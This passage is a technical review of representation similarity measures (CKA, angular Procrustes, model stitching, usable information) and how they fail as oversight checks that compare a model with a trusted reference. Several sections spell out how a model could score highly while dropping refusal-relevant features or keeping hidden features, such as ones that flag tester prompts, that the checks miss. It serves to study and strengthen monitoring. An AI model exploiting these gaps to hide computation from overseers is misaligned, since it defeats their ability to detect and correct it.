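Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures detect damage to the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted the layer's principal components one after another, starting with the smallest, and along the way trained a probe to read the sentiment of a sentence from what remained. They counted the damage as detected once a measure's distance between the damaged and intact layers exceeded its distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

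CKA detected the removal of components only after 97% of them were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected it at about 85% removed, with the probe at 70%. A variant of CCA detected it at about 55%, with the probe at 75%, but it also gave false alarms. Under this measure, the distance between the seventh layers of two models with different seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

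The threshold in this test is generous. If the reference is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, CKA starts at exactly 1, so overseers could react to a drop much smaller than the difference between two seeds. Ordinary variation between training runs would hide such a small drop if the reference were a separately trained model.

### Shifted groups and outliers

CKA overreacts to large differences just as it underreacts to small ones. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the points in a representation move together. Take a centred representation *X*, leave a fraction ρ of its points in place (the set *S*), and move all the others a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

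$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[\|x\|^2\big]}\cdot\sqrt{\dim_{PR}(X)}$$

The middle fraction compares the squared distance of the unmoved group's mean from the overall mean with the average squared length of a point. The last factor uses the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. When *c* is very large, the altered copy's table contains little more than which group each input belongs to, so the score depends only on how strongly the original separated those groups.

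The theorem also covers a single outlier, for which the first factor is about 1/*n*. With 10,000 inputs and 100 effective dimensions, moving one point of average length far enough would lower CKA to about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points kept the same arrangement.

CKA can fall sharply when a whole group of points moves, even if the distance isn't enormous. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a neighbouring cube, then moved the second set away in a random direction. Each set kept its shape and the two stayed separable, but CKA between the original and shifted data quickly dropped below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 here. RBF versions of CKA also fell, except one whose kernel was so narrow that it compared only close neighbours.

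A repeat of the test used 10,000 images and the last hidden layer of an image classifier. Shifting the activations for one group of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes reduced CKA to nearly zero. A single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy.

A penalty on CKA could discourage a shift in a model's representations that has no effect on behaviour, since a shift orthogonal to the next layer's weights doesn't change that layer's output. Such a shift can still matter to an overseer. If it separates one group of inputs from the rest, it is a new feature that a later layer could learn to use, and the overseer would want to know if that group consisted of prompts from testers. But CKA responds to the size of the shift, which is weak evidence of whether the model uses it.

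Outliers can also raise the score. If the same few inputs have very large activations in both models, those inputs dominate both tables, and CKA stays high no matter how differently the models treat the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few such inputs.

### Inflated scores

CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs and many neurons. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices. When both have *P* columns and *N* rows, it reduces to

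$$\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and 0.04 on 100,000. Trained networks use fewer effective dimensions than random matrices, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice, but it is still large enough to mislead. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with human brain recordings, shuffling the recordings so they no longer matched the images barely changed the uncorrected score.

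Much of the bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables, which compare each input with itself. These entries are always positive, and with many neurons they are large in both tables even if the models are unrelated. The standard correction leaves out the diagonals and adjusts for the centring. The corrected score can be slightly negative and averages about zero for unrelated data. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied the correction to 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, and found a score of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs.

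This correction assumes that the overseer can see every neuron. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the corrected score is too low when the data cover only a sample of neurons. For 100 neurons sampled from each of two identical representations with 101 effective dimensions, their formula implies a score of about one half. They offer an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons. The low scores are mainly a problem for brain recordings, but they would also arise if developers sampled neurons to save memory.

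A more general remedy is to shuffle the pairing of inputs many times, recompute the score each time, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling produces. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) developed this into a procedure for any similarity measure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They point out that Procrustes measures have the same kind of bias as CKA. They also warn against searching all pairs of layers and reporting the best match, because the highest chance score rises with the number of pairs. An overseer who searches for matching layers between two different models should repeat the whole search for each shuffle.

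None of this removes similarity that comes from the inputs themselves. Two nearly identical pictures will have similar activations in almost any network, even an untrained one. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of two randomized image networks, but only 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned version. Subtracting the part of each table that the similarity of the raw images could predict changed the scores to 0.43 and 0.72, so the related pair scored higher, as one would expect. This demonstration used only 20 images, which may have inflated the 0.99. In a larger test, CKA distinguished 24% of related networks from random ones before the adjustment and 50% after it, averaged over the layers.

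For a training penalty, these biases matter most within a batch, because training computes the score on perhaps a few dozen inputs at a time. On a batch that small, an uncorrected CKA can be close to 1 even before the model's representations resemble the trusted model's.

### Training a network to raise CKA

A representation-matching penalty would push up a model's CKA with the reference. The most encouraging example comes from neuroscience. Murphy and colleagues describe how Dapello and colleagues added CKA to the training loss of image networks to make them more similar to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The resulting networks behaved more like humans and were harder to fool with altered images. Raising CKA can therefore change a network's behaviour in a direction its developers wanted. The experiment was not designed to test whether the networks also kept some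 computation that was absent from the recordings.

Davari and colleagues studied how much a network's CKA can change while its behavior stays nearly the same. They started with a trained image classifier and its "CKA map", a grid of scores for every pair of layers. They then trained the classifier to match a map they chose, with a second loss term that kept its outputs close to the original ones. Whenever accuracy dropped by more than a set tolerance, the procedure gave the map less weight. In separate runs, they raised the CKA between the first and last layers and between all layers, with only a small loss of accuracy each time. They also lowered the CKA between all layers, made the maps of wide networks look like those of narrow ones, and produced maps that resembled cartoon pictures.

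A network trained to raise its centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores had moved part of one class of images far away from everything else. The training objective did not explicitly call for this shift, but it exploits the same weakness in CKA that the theorem describes.

This trick would not work as well against a trusted reference. In the map experiment, both layers of each pair belonged to the network in training, so it could create the same outlying group in both. A trusted reference is fixed, so creating a group that it lacks would lower the score. But if the reference already has a few dominant directions or outliers, the model can get most of the score by reproducing those. Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA altogether, and they say that some of the transformations they study may not come up in many applications. They advise the most caution when nobody controlled how a model was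 trained, but a model trained on the score itself calls for at least as much.

Cloos and colleagues optimized random noise towards fixed references, the monkey recordings. In the experiment on colour and motion, CKA failed in the same way as plain regression. The score approached its maximum, but a decoder still distinguished the two conditions less well in the optimized data than in the recordings. Not all of the other four datasets showed this gap. It arose because optimization captured the largest components first and reached small ones only when the score was already very high.

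When CKA is used as a penalty, the last small increase toward 1 may therefore matter more than all the earlier ones. A model that stops at a CKA of 0.99 could match the broad layout of the reference but miss a small feature that its refusals depend on. However, the noise in this experiment had no task of its own, and a model that starts as a copy of the reference would already have all the small features. It would have to lose them during training, which CKA would do little to prevent.

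*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) tested CKA in a setting closer to the oversight scheme, by resetting some layers of a copy of a language model and then training the copy to match the original. Training on CKA alone aligned the representations but left the next-token predictions wrong. According to the paper, a model can reach a CKA of 0.99 and still compute a different function. Training on the output scores alone restored the ability to predict the next token without aligning the representations. Training on both aligned the representations and restored the ability, but the output term was responsible for restoring the ability.

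CKA ignores rotations, so a rotated copy of the reference's final state has a CKA of 1 with the original. But the unembedding matrix depends on particular coordinates, so applying it to the rotated state gives the wrong logits. In an ordinary training run, the task loss would determine which rotation the model uses, even though the penalty was supposed to keep the task loss in check. Anyone who trains on CKA should at least add a KL penalty or another term that compares outputs. Squared distance with no map doesn't have this weakness, because it fixes the coordinates.

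### Training a network to lower CKA

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained groups of networks to lower their CKA similarity rather than raise it, so that they would learn different features from the same data. Each new network had to solve the task while keeping its middle layers dissimilar, by CKA, from those of earlier networks.

Training image classifiers to have low CKA with one another led them to learn different and useful features. Yunis trained the networks on one set of images, then combined their features and fitted a linear classifier on another set. The linear classifier reached 29.8% accuracy when the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and 35.7% when they had been trained for low CKA.

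Adding the CKA term did not improve test loss for small language models trained on children's stories and tested on simple encyclopedia articles. The loss was 7.69 with the term and 7.68 without it, and four variants of the method did no better. The CKA between the models' representations dropped as intended, but the gradients of their prediction losses remained as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the models had learned to satisfy the objective while their output behaviour stayed very similar. This evidence is somewhat indirect, since it rests on gradients and test losses rather than a comparison of individual predictions.

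Yunis suspected that the method compared too few inputs. Each batch had 64 sequences, and each sequence gave a vector of 196,608 numbers. By the approximation above, unrelated random data of that shape would have an uncorrected CKA of 0.9997, so the score was a poor measure of similarity. But one of the variants compared single tokens, with 16,384 vectors of 768 numbers each, for which the chance level is only about 0.04. That variant also failed, so the bias cannot be the whole explanation. Yunis's own explanation is that predicting text takes up so much of a small model's capacity that little is left for solving the task in a truly different way, and rearranging the same solution is easier.

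This result applies only partly to the overseers' scheme, because they would be trying to raise the score. It shows that CKA can fall a long way while behaviour stays nearly the same, so a low score is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. A model whose behaviour changes while its CKA stays high is more dangerous. The damaged language model and the optimized noise are evidence that this can happen, since the score went up in both cases.

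### Angular Procrustes and what it still misses

A natural response is to train on a measure that is harder to satisfy. Angular Procrustes uses the angle instead of the cosine, rescaled so that a perfect match scores 1:

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}\right)$$

Near a perfect match, a small change in the cosine produces a large change in the angle, so the angle-based measure is more sensitive to small features than CKA. In the ten-feature example, it gives 0.805, 0.937 and 0.980 for extra features of variance 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The smallest feature lowers the score by 0.02, about 4,000 times as much as it lowers CKA.

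Under CKA, the pressure to remove a feature almost disappears as the feature shrinks. Under angular Procrustes, the pressure stays about the same because the shortfall is roughly proportional to the feature's standard deviation *s*, so training could remove a useless feature completely. This only holds when the rest of the match is nearly perfect. If the model already has another unmatched feature of variance 1, the pressure on one of variance 0.01 drops to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A model that has learned any substantial new skill would therefore lose most of the protection that angular Procrustes adds.

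Experiments support the claim that angular Procrustes is stricter than CKA. When Cloos and colleagues optimized noise to raise its angular Procrustes score, the noise picked up small components much earlier than when they optimized for CKA. They also optimized pairs of measures together on one of the monkey datasets to find which combinations of scores were possible. A high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but angular Procrustes scores could vary widely when CKA was high. Ding and colleagues also favour Procrustes distance. They ranked several measures by how well the distance between two representations predicted differences in what the networks could do, and Procrustes distance performed consistently well.

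It still ignores rotations, so it would not have specified which coordinates the damaged language model should use. It also becomes less sensitive to an extra feature as layers get wider. With 1,000 shared features, an extra feature with a variance of 1 gives a score of 0.980, the same score that an extra feature with a variance of 0.01 gives with ten shared features. It is also slower to compute because every batch requires the singular values of a large matrix.

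No measure of this kind can make up for a poor choice of inputs. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using a close relative of CKA that correlates two tables of distances. One system compares objects by the distance between them, and the other by the angle. The two tables were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, because objects that were far apart also differed in angle. The correlation was low for a set of dogs and aeroplanes, though neither system had changed. Ding and colleagues likewise found a set of models whose performance on unfamiliar data varied, but none of the measures they tested could predict the differences better than chance from the representations of familiar data.

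Overseers would also have to decide what score is good enough, and the experiments don't establish a general threshold. Cloos and colleagues found that an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough to recover most of the task information in one dataset, while another required more than 0.8. The thresholds for CKA were different again. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, and instead joins two networks and measures how well the combination works.

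## Stitching two models together to test their similarity

Stitching tests whether one model's activations can replace another's. Researchers feed the activations into the other model's later layers and measure how much the combined model's accuracy drops. This drop is easier to interpret than a CKA score. But a small drop shows only that the activations contain information the later layers can use. It doesn't show what else they contain or how the first model uses them.

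### The procedure

The *sender* supplies the activations and the *receiver* processes them. Researchers freeze both networks, cut each at a chosen layer, and place a small connector *s* between the sender's early layers and the receiver's late ones. Only the connector trains. With an overseen model as the sender and the trusted reference as the receiver, the stitched network computes

$$g_{\text{ref}}\big(s(h(x))\big)$$

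where *h* is the model's early part and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's late part. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the *stitching penalty* as the stitched network's loss, with the best available connector, minus the receiver's own loss. Despite its name, it is a measurement and not a training term.

The connector has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. It is usually a linear map plus a constant, applied in the same way at every image position or text token. As a check, Bansal and colleagues also used a network with random weights as the sender. Performance fell sharply, especially at later layers, so the connector could not replace the sender's trained layers.

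There are two main ways to train a connector. *Task loss matching* trains it so that the stitched network gives the correct answers, or the answers the receiver would give on its own. *Direct matching* minimizes the mean squared distance between the connector's output and the receiver's usual activations, $\mathbb{E}\,\|s(h(x))-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2$. A representation-matching penalty with a forward map fits the same kind of connector.

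### Early evidence that networks are interchangeable

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether two image networks capture the same visual information. Bansal and colleagues write that Lenc and Vedaldi showed that some early layers of a network trained to recognize places were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier.

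Bansal and colleagues then used stitching to decide between two hypotheses about training. The "snowflakes" hypothesis is that every successful network has its own kind of internals. The "Anna Karenina" hypothesis, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, is that all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. The results favoured the second. When image classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, layers from one could replace those of another at any depth, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. Layers from networks that had learned their features without labels could also replace those of networks trained with labels, with a drop of at most 5 points.

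Stronger networks also improved weaker ones. A classifier trained on 10,000 images became more accurate when it ran on activations from one trained on 25,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. These results are encouraging for oversight with a weaker trusted model, because they suggest that its later layers could run on the stronger model's activations.

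Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently reached similar results and compared the two kinds of connector. Task loss matching was almost perfect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, while direct matching worked at many layers but failed badly at several. When they stitched a network to itself and trained the connector to lower CKA without losing accuracy, CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed.

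Bansal and colleagues consider it an advantage that stitching ignores irrelevant features. If someone appends 1,000 random coordinates to a layer, CKA falls, but a connector can give those coordinates zero weight, so the stitched network works as before. This is a drawback for oversight, because the connector could just as easily discard 1,000 coordinates that the model's own later layers use to deceive people.

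### Distant layers that stitch well

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks. A sender's layer worked with every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, with accuracy near 90% even when the two layers were far apart. They had expected each layer to fit only one or two nearby layers in the other network. Stitching with untrained networks mostly failed, so the power of the connectors alone does not explain the result.

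They suggested that late layers may keep enough information for the receiver to start again from an early stage, or that the connector may produce activations quite unlike the receiver's usual ones that still lead to the right answers. They call the second explanation the "hacking" hypothesis. They found that task-trained connectors typically produced activations further from the usual ones than directly matched connectors did, but the differences were too small and irregular to settle the question.

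Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found clearer evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched each network to itself at every pair of layers. Each layer should be most similar to itself, since a connector that changes nothing reproduces the original network. They also stitched together separately trained networks of the same design, where each layer should be most similar to the corresponding layer in the other network. The table gives the share of layers for which the correct match scored highest on each measure.

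| Measure | Same ResNet-18 | Same transformer | Two ResNet-18s | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching (accuracy) | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching (distance) | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

The transformers have 12 blocks, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time, and task loss matching between two transformers did barely better. Its failures within a single network are more surprising, because training started from the directly matched connector and moved away from it, even though that connector changes nothing when a layer is stitched to itself.

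To check the connectors' outputs, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its ordinary activations from those caused by unfamiliar images. Most task-trained connectors produced out-of-distribution activations, which the detectors could often separate perfectly from ordinary ones. This happened even when some layers were stitched to themselves. By contrast, direct matching produced ordinary activations when it gave high accuracy.

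A high score from a connector trained on task loss may therefore depend on activations that the reference never produces in normal use. Developers trust the reference because of how it behaves on ordinary activations, so its answers on unusual ones are weak evidence about the overseen model. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing a *lack* of similarity, but a low score is not conclusive, because training can fail to find a connector that would have worked.

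### Networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can distinguish networks that solve a task with different information. They trained one ResNet-18 to name handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another to name the background colour whatever the digit. They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which each digit had its own background colour, so that either shape or colour was enough to identify it. At all five places where they cut the networks, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

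The colour network might have passed along shape information that it didn't use itself. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured squares and stitched it into a classifier of grey digits. They gave the stitched network only coloured squares as inputs, so there were no digit shapes to pass along. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the digit classifier on digits.

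Stitching also succeeded when the input was random noise grouped into classes. The team drew one random vector for each of ten classes, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed these through a connector into the shape network. Accuracy again matched or exceeded the network's own. In an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was below 5% when the clustered noise entered before either of the first two blocks, 96.59% before the third, and 100% at later points. An image network stitched into the last layer of a birdsong classifier sorted ten classes of images with 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong classifier's 77.98% on birdsong.

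Smith and colleagues attribute these results mainly to clustering. Clusters are enough because, if ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a single linear map can send each of them to any chosen target. The connector can therefore send the "red" cluster to whatever activations make the receiver answer "zero", regardless of what the clusters stand for. The team also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked too, especially at later layers.

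Some pairs of models stitch poorly. When the sender was a network trained to recognize ImageNet objects by shape and the receiver was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the stitched model reached at most 49.17% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the receiver alone. Smith and colleagues suspect that the sender was too weak at its own task. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models stitch reliably with appropriate training, even when they differ in training data and objective. This could mean the models have similar features, or that the connectors are flexible enough to compensate for their differences.

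The clustering argument probably applies less to language models. A language model has to distinguish far more contexts than its layers have dimensions, so no linear map can pair them all up arbitrarily. A stitch that preserves all the next-token probabilities should therefore be stronger evidence of similarity than one that preserves ten image classes. But if an overseer scores only whether the stitched model refuses or complies, the stitch has to preserve just two classes, and its success should be weaker evidence.

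### A small case with shape and colour

Suppose each image shows a circle or a square on a red or blue background. Let *d* be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let *c* be +1 for a red background and −1 for a blue one. The reference model represents shape, so $h_{\text{ref}}=d$, and its later layers output "circle" when $h_{\text{ref}}$ is positive. The overseen model represents background colour, so $h=c$. In the comparison images, every circle is on a red background and every square is on a blue one.

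If the connector copies *c*, the stitched network is right every time. Direct matching doesn't reveal the difference either, because *c* equals *d* on every image and the distance is therefore zero in both directions. But on a blue circle, the reference would answer "circle" and the stitched network would answer "square".

Images in which colour and shape conflict reveal the difference. If colour and shape agree in a fraction *p* of the images, and the two colours are equally common, as are the two shapes, the best linear map from colour to shape explains $(2p-1)^2$ of the variance in shape.

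| Images where the cues agree | Accuracy of the stitched network | $R^2$ of the direct match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.960 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.640 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

When 1% of the images conflict, accuracy falls by 0.01 and $R^2$ by about 0.04, so direct matching is the more sensitive test.

Images in which shape and colour conflict do not help if the model represents both cues, so that $h=(c,\,d)$. The connector then copies the shape and ignores the colour. The stitched network is right on every image, including blue circles, and the distance is again zero. But the test does not involve the model's own later layers, which might decide by colour alone. Success shows only that shape is present in a form the reference can use. The model may also represent other information, and it may not use shape at all. If the second cue were a sign that the prompt comes from a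 tester, this stitch would not reveal that the model represents it.

### Direct matching followed by a functional test

Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the connector by distance and then judging it by the receiver's accuracy. They compared this score with differences in what a linear probe could decode from the layers of image classifiers trained on three datasets, and found rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.98. Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had favoured, was less consistent, and in one test with transformers its correlation was not statistically significant.

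A penalty with a forward map already minimizes the distance. The functional test would also measure whether the remaining mismatch affects the reference's later layers. If the model had lost a small feature that triggers refusals, the distance would barely change, but the stitched network might stop refusing. Developers could add this difference in outputs to the training loss.

The addition would still leave extra structure unconstrained, as any forward map does. These experiments kept both networks frozen, so they provide no evidence about how readily a model would develop such structure during training.

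### Functional latent alignment and invariance tests

Direct matching can be too strict, because it counts differences that the receiver's later layers ignore, and task loss matching too lenient. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a middle course called functional latent alignment. It compares activations at the stitched layer *j* and at every later layer up to the one before the output, *k*:

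$$\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\,\frac{\big\|\tilde h_l(x)-h_{\text{ref},l}(x)\big\|}{\big\|h_{\text{ref},l}(x)\big\|}$$

Here $\tilde h_l$ is the receiver's activation at layer *l* when it runs on the connector's output, $h_{\text{ref},l}$ is the activation at the same layer in normal use, and the weights $C_l$ sum to 1. In a penalty, this would count a small mismatch more heavily if the reference's later layers amplify it.

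The new loss alone does not solve the problem of different cues. The team trained one network on photographs with an added pixel pattern whose colour indicated the class, and stitched it into a network trained on ordinary photographs. Measured similarity was high at deep layers with every connector they tried, including the new one.

Changing the inputs allowed the test to distinguish the pixel-trained network from networks that differed only in random seed. For each training image, the team started from random noise and adjusted it until the sender's activations at the cut nearly matched those for the image. They then trained the connector on these synthetic images, using the receiver's responses to them as the target, and tested it on ordinary photographs. The pixel-trained network's similarity fell to chance, while that of the other networks fell less. When the team used the true labels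 as the target instead, the test did not detect the difference, because the training did not use the receiver's responses to the synthetic images.

In the shape and colour case, a sender that represents only colour would yield synthetic images with the right colour but arbitrary shapes. The reference would respond to them inconsistently, and no connector could predict its responses from colour. The overseer would not need to know in advance that colour was the cue.

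The reference should be the sender if the test is meant to find structure that the model has and the reference lacks. Suppose the reference represents only shape, while the model represents both shape and colour. If the model is the sender, the synthetic images made from it preserve both cues, so the reference responds consistently and the model passes. If the reference is the sender, the images vary in colour. The model's responses then vary too if its later layers use colour, and it fails.

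If the test were used as a penalty in that direction, it would push the model to discard information that the reference does not represent. This would discourage the use of hidden cues, but also useful skills that need such information. The penalty would not constrain what the model's later layers compute from information the two models share.

The method is also harder to apply to text, because a prompt cannot change by tiny steps the way an image can. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so overseers would have to accept near matches or adjust the token vectors directly. The tests so far cover only image classifiers. No single connector was best in those tests, since the ones that gave higher similarity in transformers tended to exploit more cues that neither network had learned.

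### The two-way requirement

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives stitching a basis in information theory. *Usable information* is how much a limited family of predictors can reduce uncertainty about an answer by using a representation. The limit is essential for language models because, if activations determine the exact prompt, any layer contains all the information in any other, and an unlimited connector could stitch any two models.

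Let *Z* be the model's activations, $Z_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's and *Y* the correct answer, and let the predictors $\mathcal V$ consist of the reference's later layers with or without a connector in front. The usable information that the reference's activations add to the model's is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_{\text{ref}}\to Y\mid Z)=\max\Big(0,\;\inf_s \text{CE}\big(g_{\text{ref}}(s(Z)),Y\big)-\text{CE}\big(g_{\text{ref}}(Z_{\text{ref}}),Y\big)\Big)$$

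where CE is the cross-entropy loss. The right-hand side is the stitching penalty, cut off at zero. A value of zero means that the reference's activations offer these predictors nothing about the answer that the model's activations lack. It puts no limit on what the model has in addition. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require stitching to work in both directions. They divide the stitched accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy each way and take the lower of the two ratios.

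They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks and found that the two directions often gave quite different results. Stitching nearly always worked when each layer could predict the other almost perfectly, but it also worked for many pairs that predicted each other poorly. In one set of networks, layers seemed more similar when the task was to sort images into 20 broad categories than into 100 narrow ones. A detailed task is therefore a stricter test. For a language model, matching the full next-token probabilities is a stricter test than getting the final answer right.

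The reverse stitch would help when the model represents both colour and shape but decides by colour. It feeds the reference's shape information into the model's later layers and checks whether they still give the model's usual answers, which they would not for a blue circle. Penalising this failure would be more selective than penalising low reverse predictivity, because it would ignore extra information that has no effect on the answers. It would still penalise a new skill that changes them. It would miss any cue that matters only on inputs outside the comparison, as well as new computation that the later layers perform on shared information. The connector should be fitted by direct matching, since one trained on the task might succeed by producing out-of-distribution activations.

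### How alignment limits the stitching error

Insulla and colleagues extend their bound for linear maps to cover errors on the task itself. Let $K_{\text{ref}}$ again be the Lipschitz constant of the reference's later layers, $R_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's mean squared error, $R_{\text{stitch}}$ the stitched network's, and $\tilde A$ the variance in the reference's layer that the best linear map from the model leaves unexplained. Their bound is equivalent to

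$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{R_{\text{ref}}}+K_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{\tilde A}$$

They derive $\tilde A$ from kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, but it weights the components differently:

$$\tilde A=\sum_j \lambda_{\text{ref},j}\Big(1-\sum_i\langle u_i,u_{\text{ref},j}\rangle^2\Big)$$

$\tilde A$ uses only the reference's variance $\lambda_{\text{ref},j}$, whereas CKA uses the product of both models' variances, so $\tilde A$ is more sensitive to small features that the model has lost. In the earlier example, where the model lacks the reference's eleventh feature (variance 0.01), CKA is 0.999995 and $\tilde A$ is 0.01. If $K_{\text{ref}}$ is 10 and the reference's error is 0.04, the bound means the stitched error can be as high as $(0.2+1)^2=1.44$. A threshold on $\tilde A$ would therefore give an overseer a guarantee that a threshold on CKA alone does not, but $K_{\text{ref}}$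 for a real transformer is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful.

The bound does not work in reverse. Insulla and colleagues note that two representations can stitch well without being aligned, and the clustered noise is an extreme example. A penalty based on this bound would also not limit what the model adds, which is true of any forward match.

They also prove that the choice of layer matters. If only a linear layer remains after the cut in each network, the stitched error equals the sender's own error, whatever the receiver represents. Stitching just before the output therefore tests how well the sender does the task, not how similar the two networks are. To compare representations, overseers have to cut earlier, where the receiver still has nonlinear layers to run.

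## How far separately trained models share features

If all competent language models learned the same features, an overseer could translate a new model's activations into a trusted reference model's features and look more closely at whatever failed to translate. But if competent models differ widely for harmless reasons, some activations will normally fail to translate, and the overseer learns little from it. The degree of overlap matters most when the reference is a separately trained model, because a model trained from an earlier checkpoint starts with that checkpoint's features.

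Models can "converge" in at least three senses. They may have a similar overall geometry, arranging the same inputs in similar ways. They may share individual features, so that a neuron or direction in one responds to the same inputs as its counterpart in the other. Or they may carry out the same computation, step by step. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, draw similar distinctions and add that models may agree in a weaker sense by giving the same outputs. Models can agree in one of these ways and differ in the others.

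### Nearly equal outputs with different representations

Write $f(x)$ for a language model's final activation vector and $g(y)$ for token *y*'s vector in the unembedding matrix. The output probabilities are then

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

If two such models have activation vectors of the same length and assign exactly the same probabilities on every input, their final activations must match up to an invertible linear map. The proof assumes *diversity*, meaning that the activations and the unembedding vectors each span the whole space.

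Separately trained models never have exactly the same output distributions, though, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their final activations. Their construction starts with a model whose activations form one cluster per label. A second model has the clusters in a different arrangement, with the unembedding vectors rearranged to match, so every input keeps its top label. Lengthening the unembedding vectors in both models brings the top label's probability close to 1 and the KL divergence close to zero, without moving the clusters. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match,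 never rose above 0.001.

This is possible because the KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so the models' ranking of labels that both give very low probability barely affects it. Language models often give most tokens very low probability, since only a few next tokens are plausible in most contexts.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between output distributions that does carry over to representations. Their *log-likelihood variance distance* gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. Its main ingredient, for a label *y*, is

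$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}$$

where $\psi(y;p)$ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$ for a fixed comparison label $y_0$. The distance takes the largest such value over the labels, together with similar terms that swap the roles of labels and inputs. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two final representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where *M* is the length of the activation vector and a dissimilarity of zero means a match up to an invertible linear map.

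The guarantee requires a slightly stronger form of diversity for a set containing all labels but one. The log-probabilities must also vary when measured relative to the comparison label and a comparison input, and the covariance matrices in the proof must be non-singular. The bound is informative only when ε is below $1/(2M)$, which is about 0.0001 for vectors of 4,096 numbers. It covers only the final activations and the unembedding vectors, because the theory for earlier layers is still an open problem.

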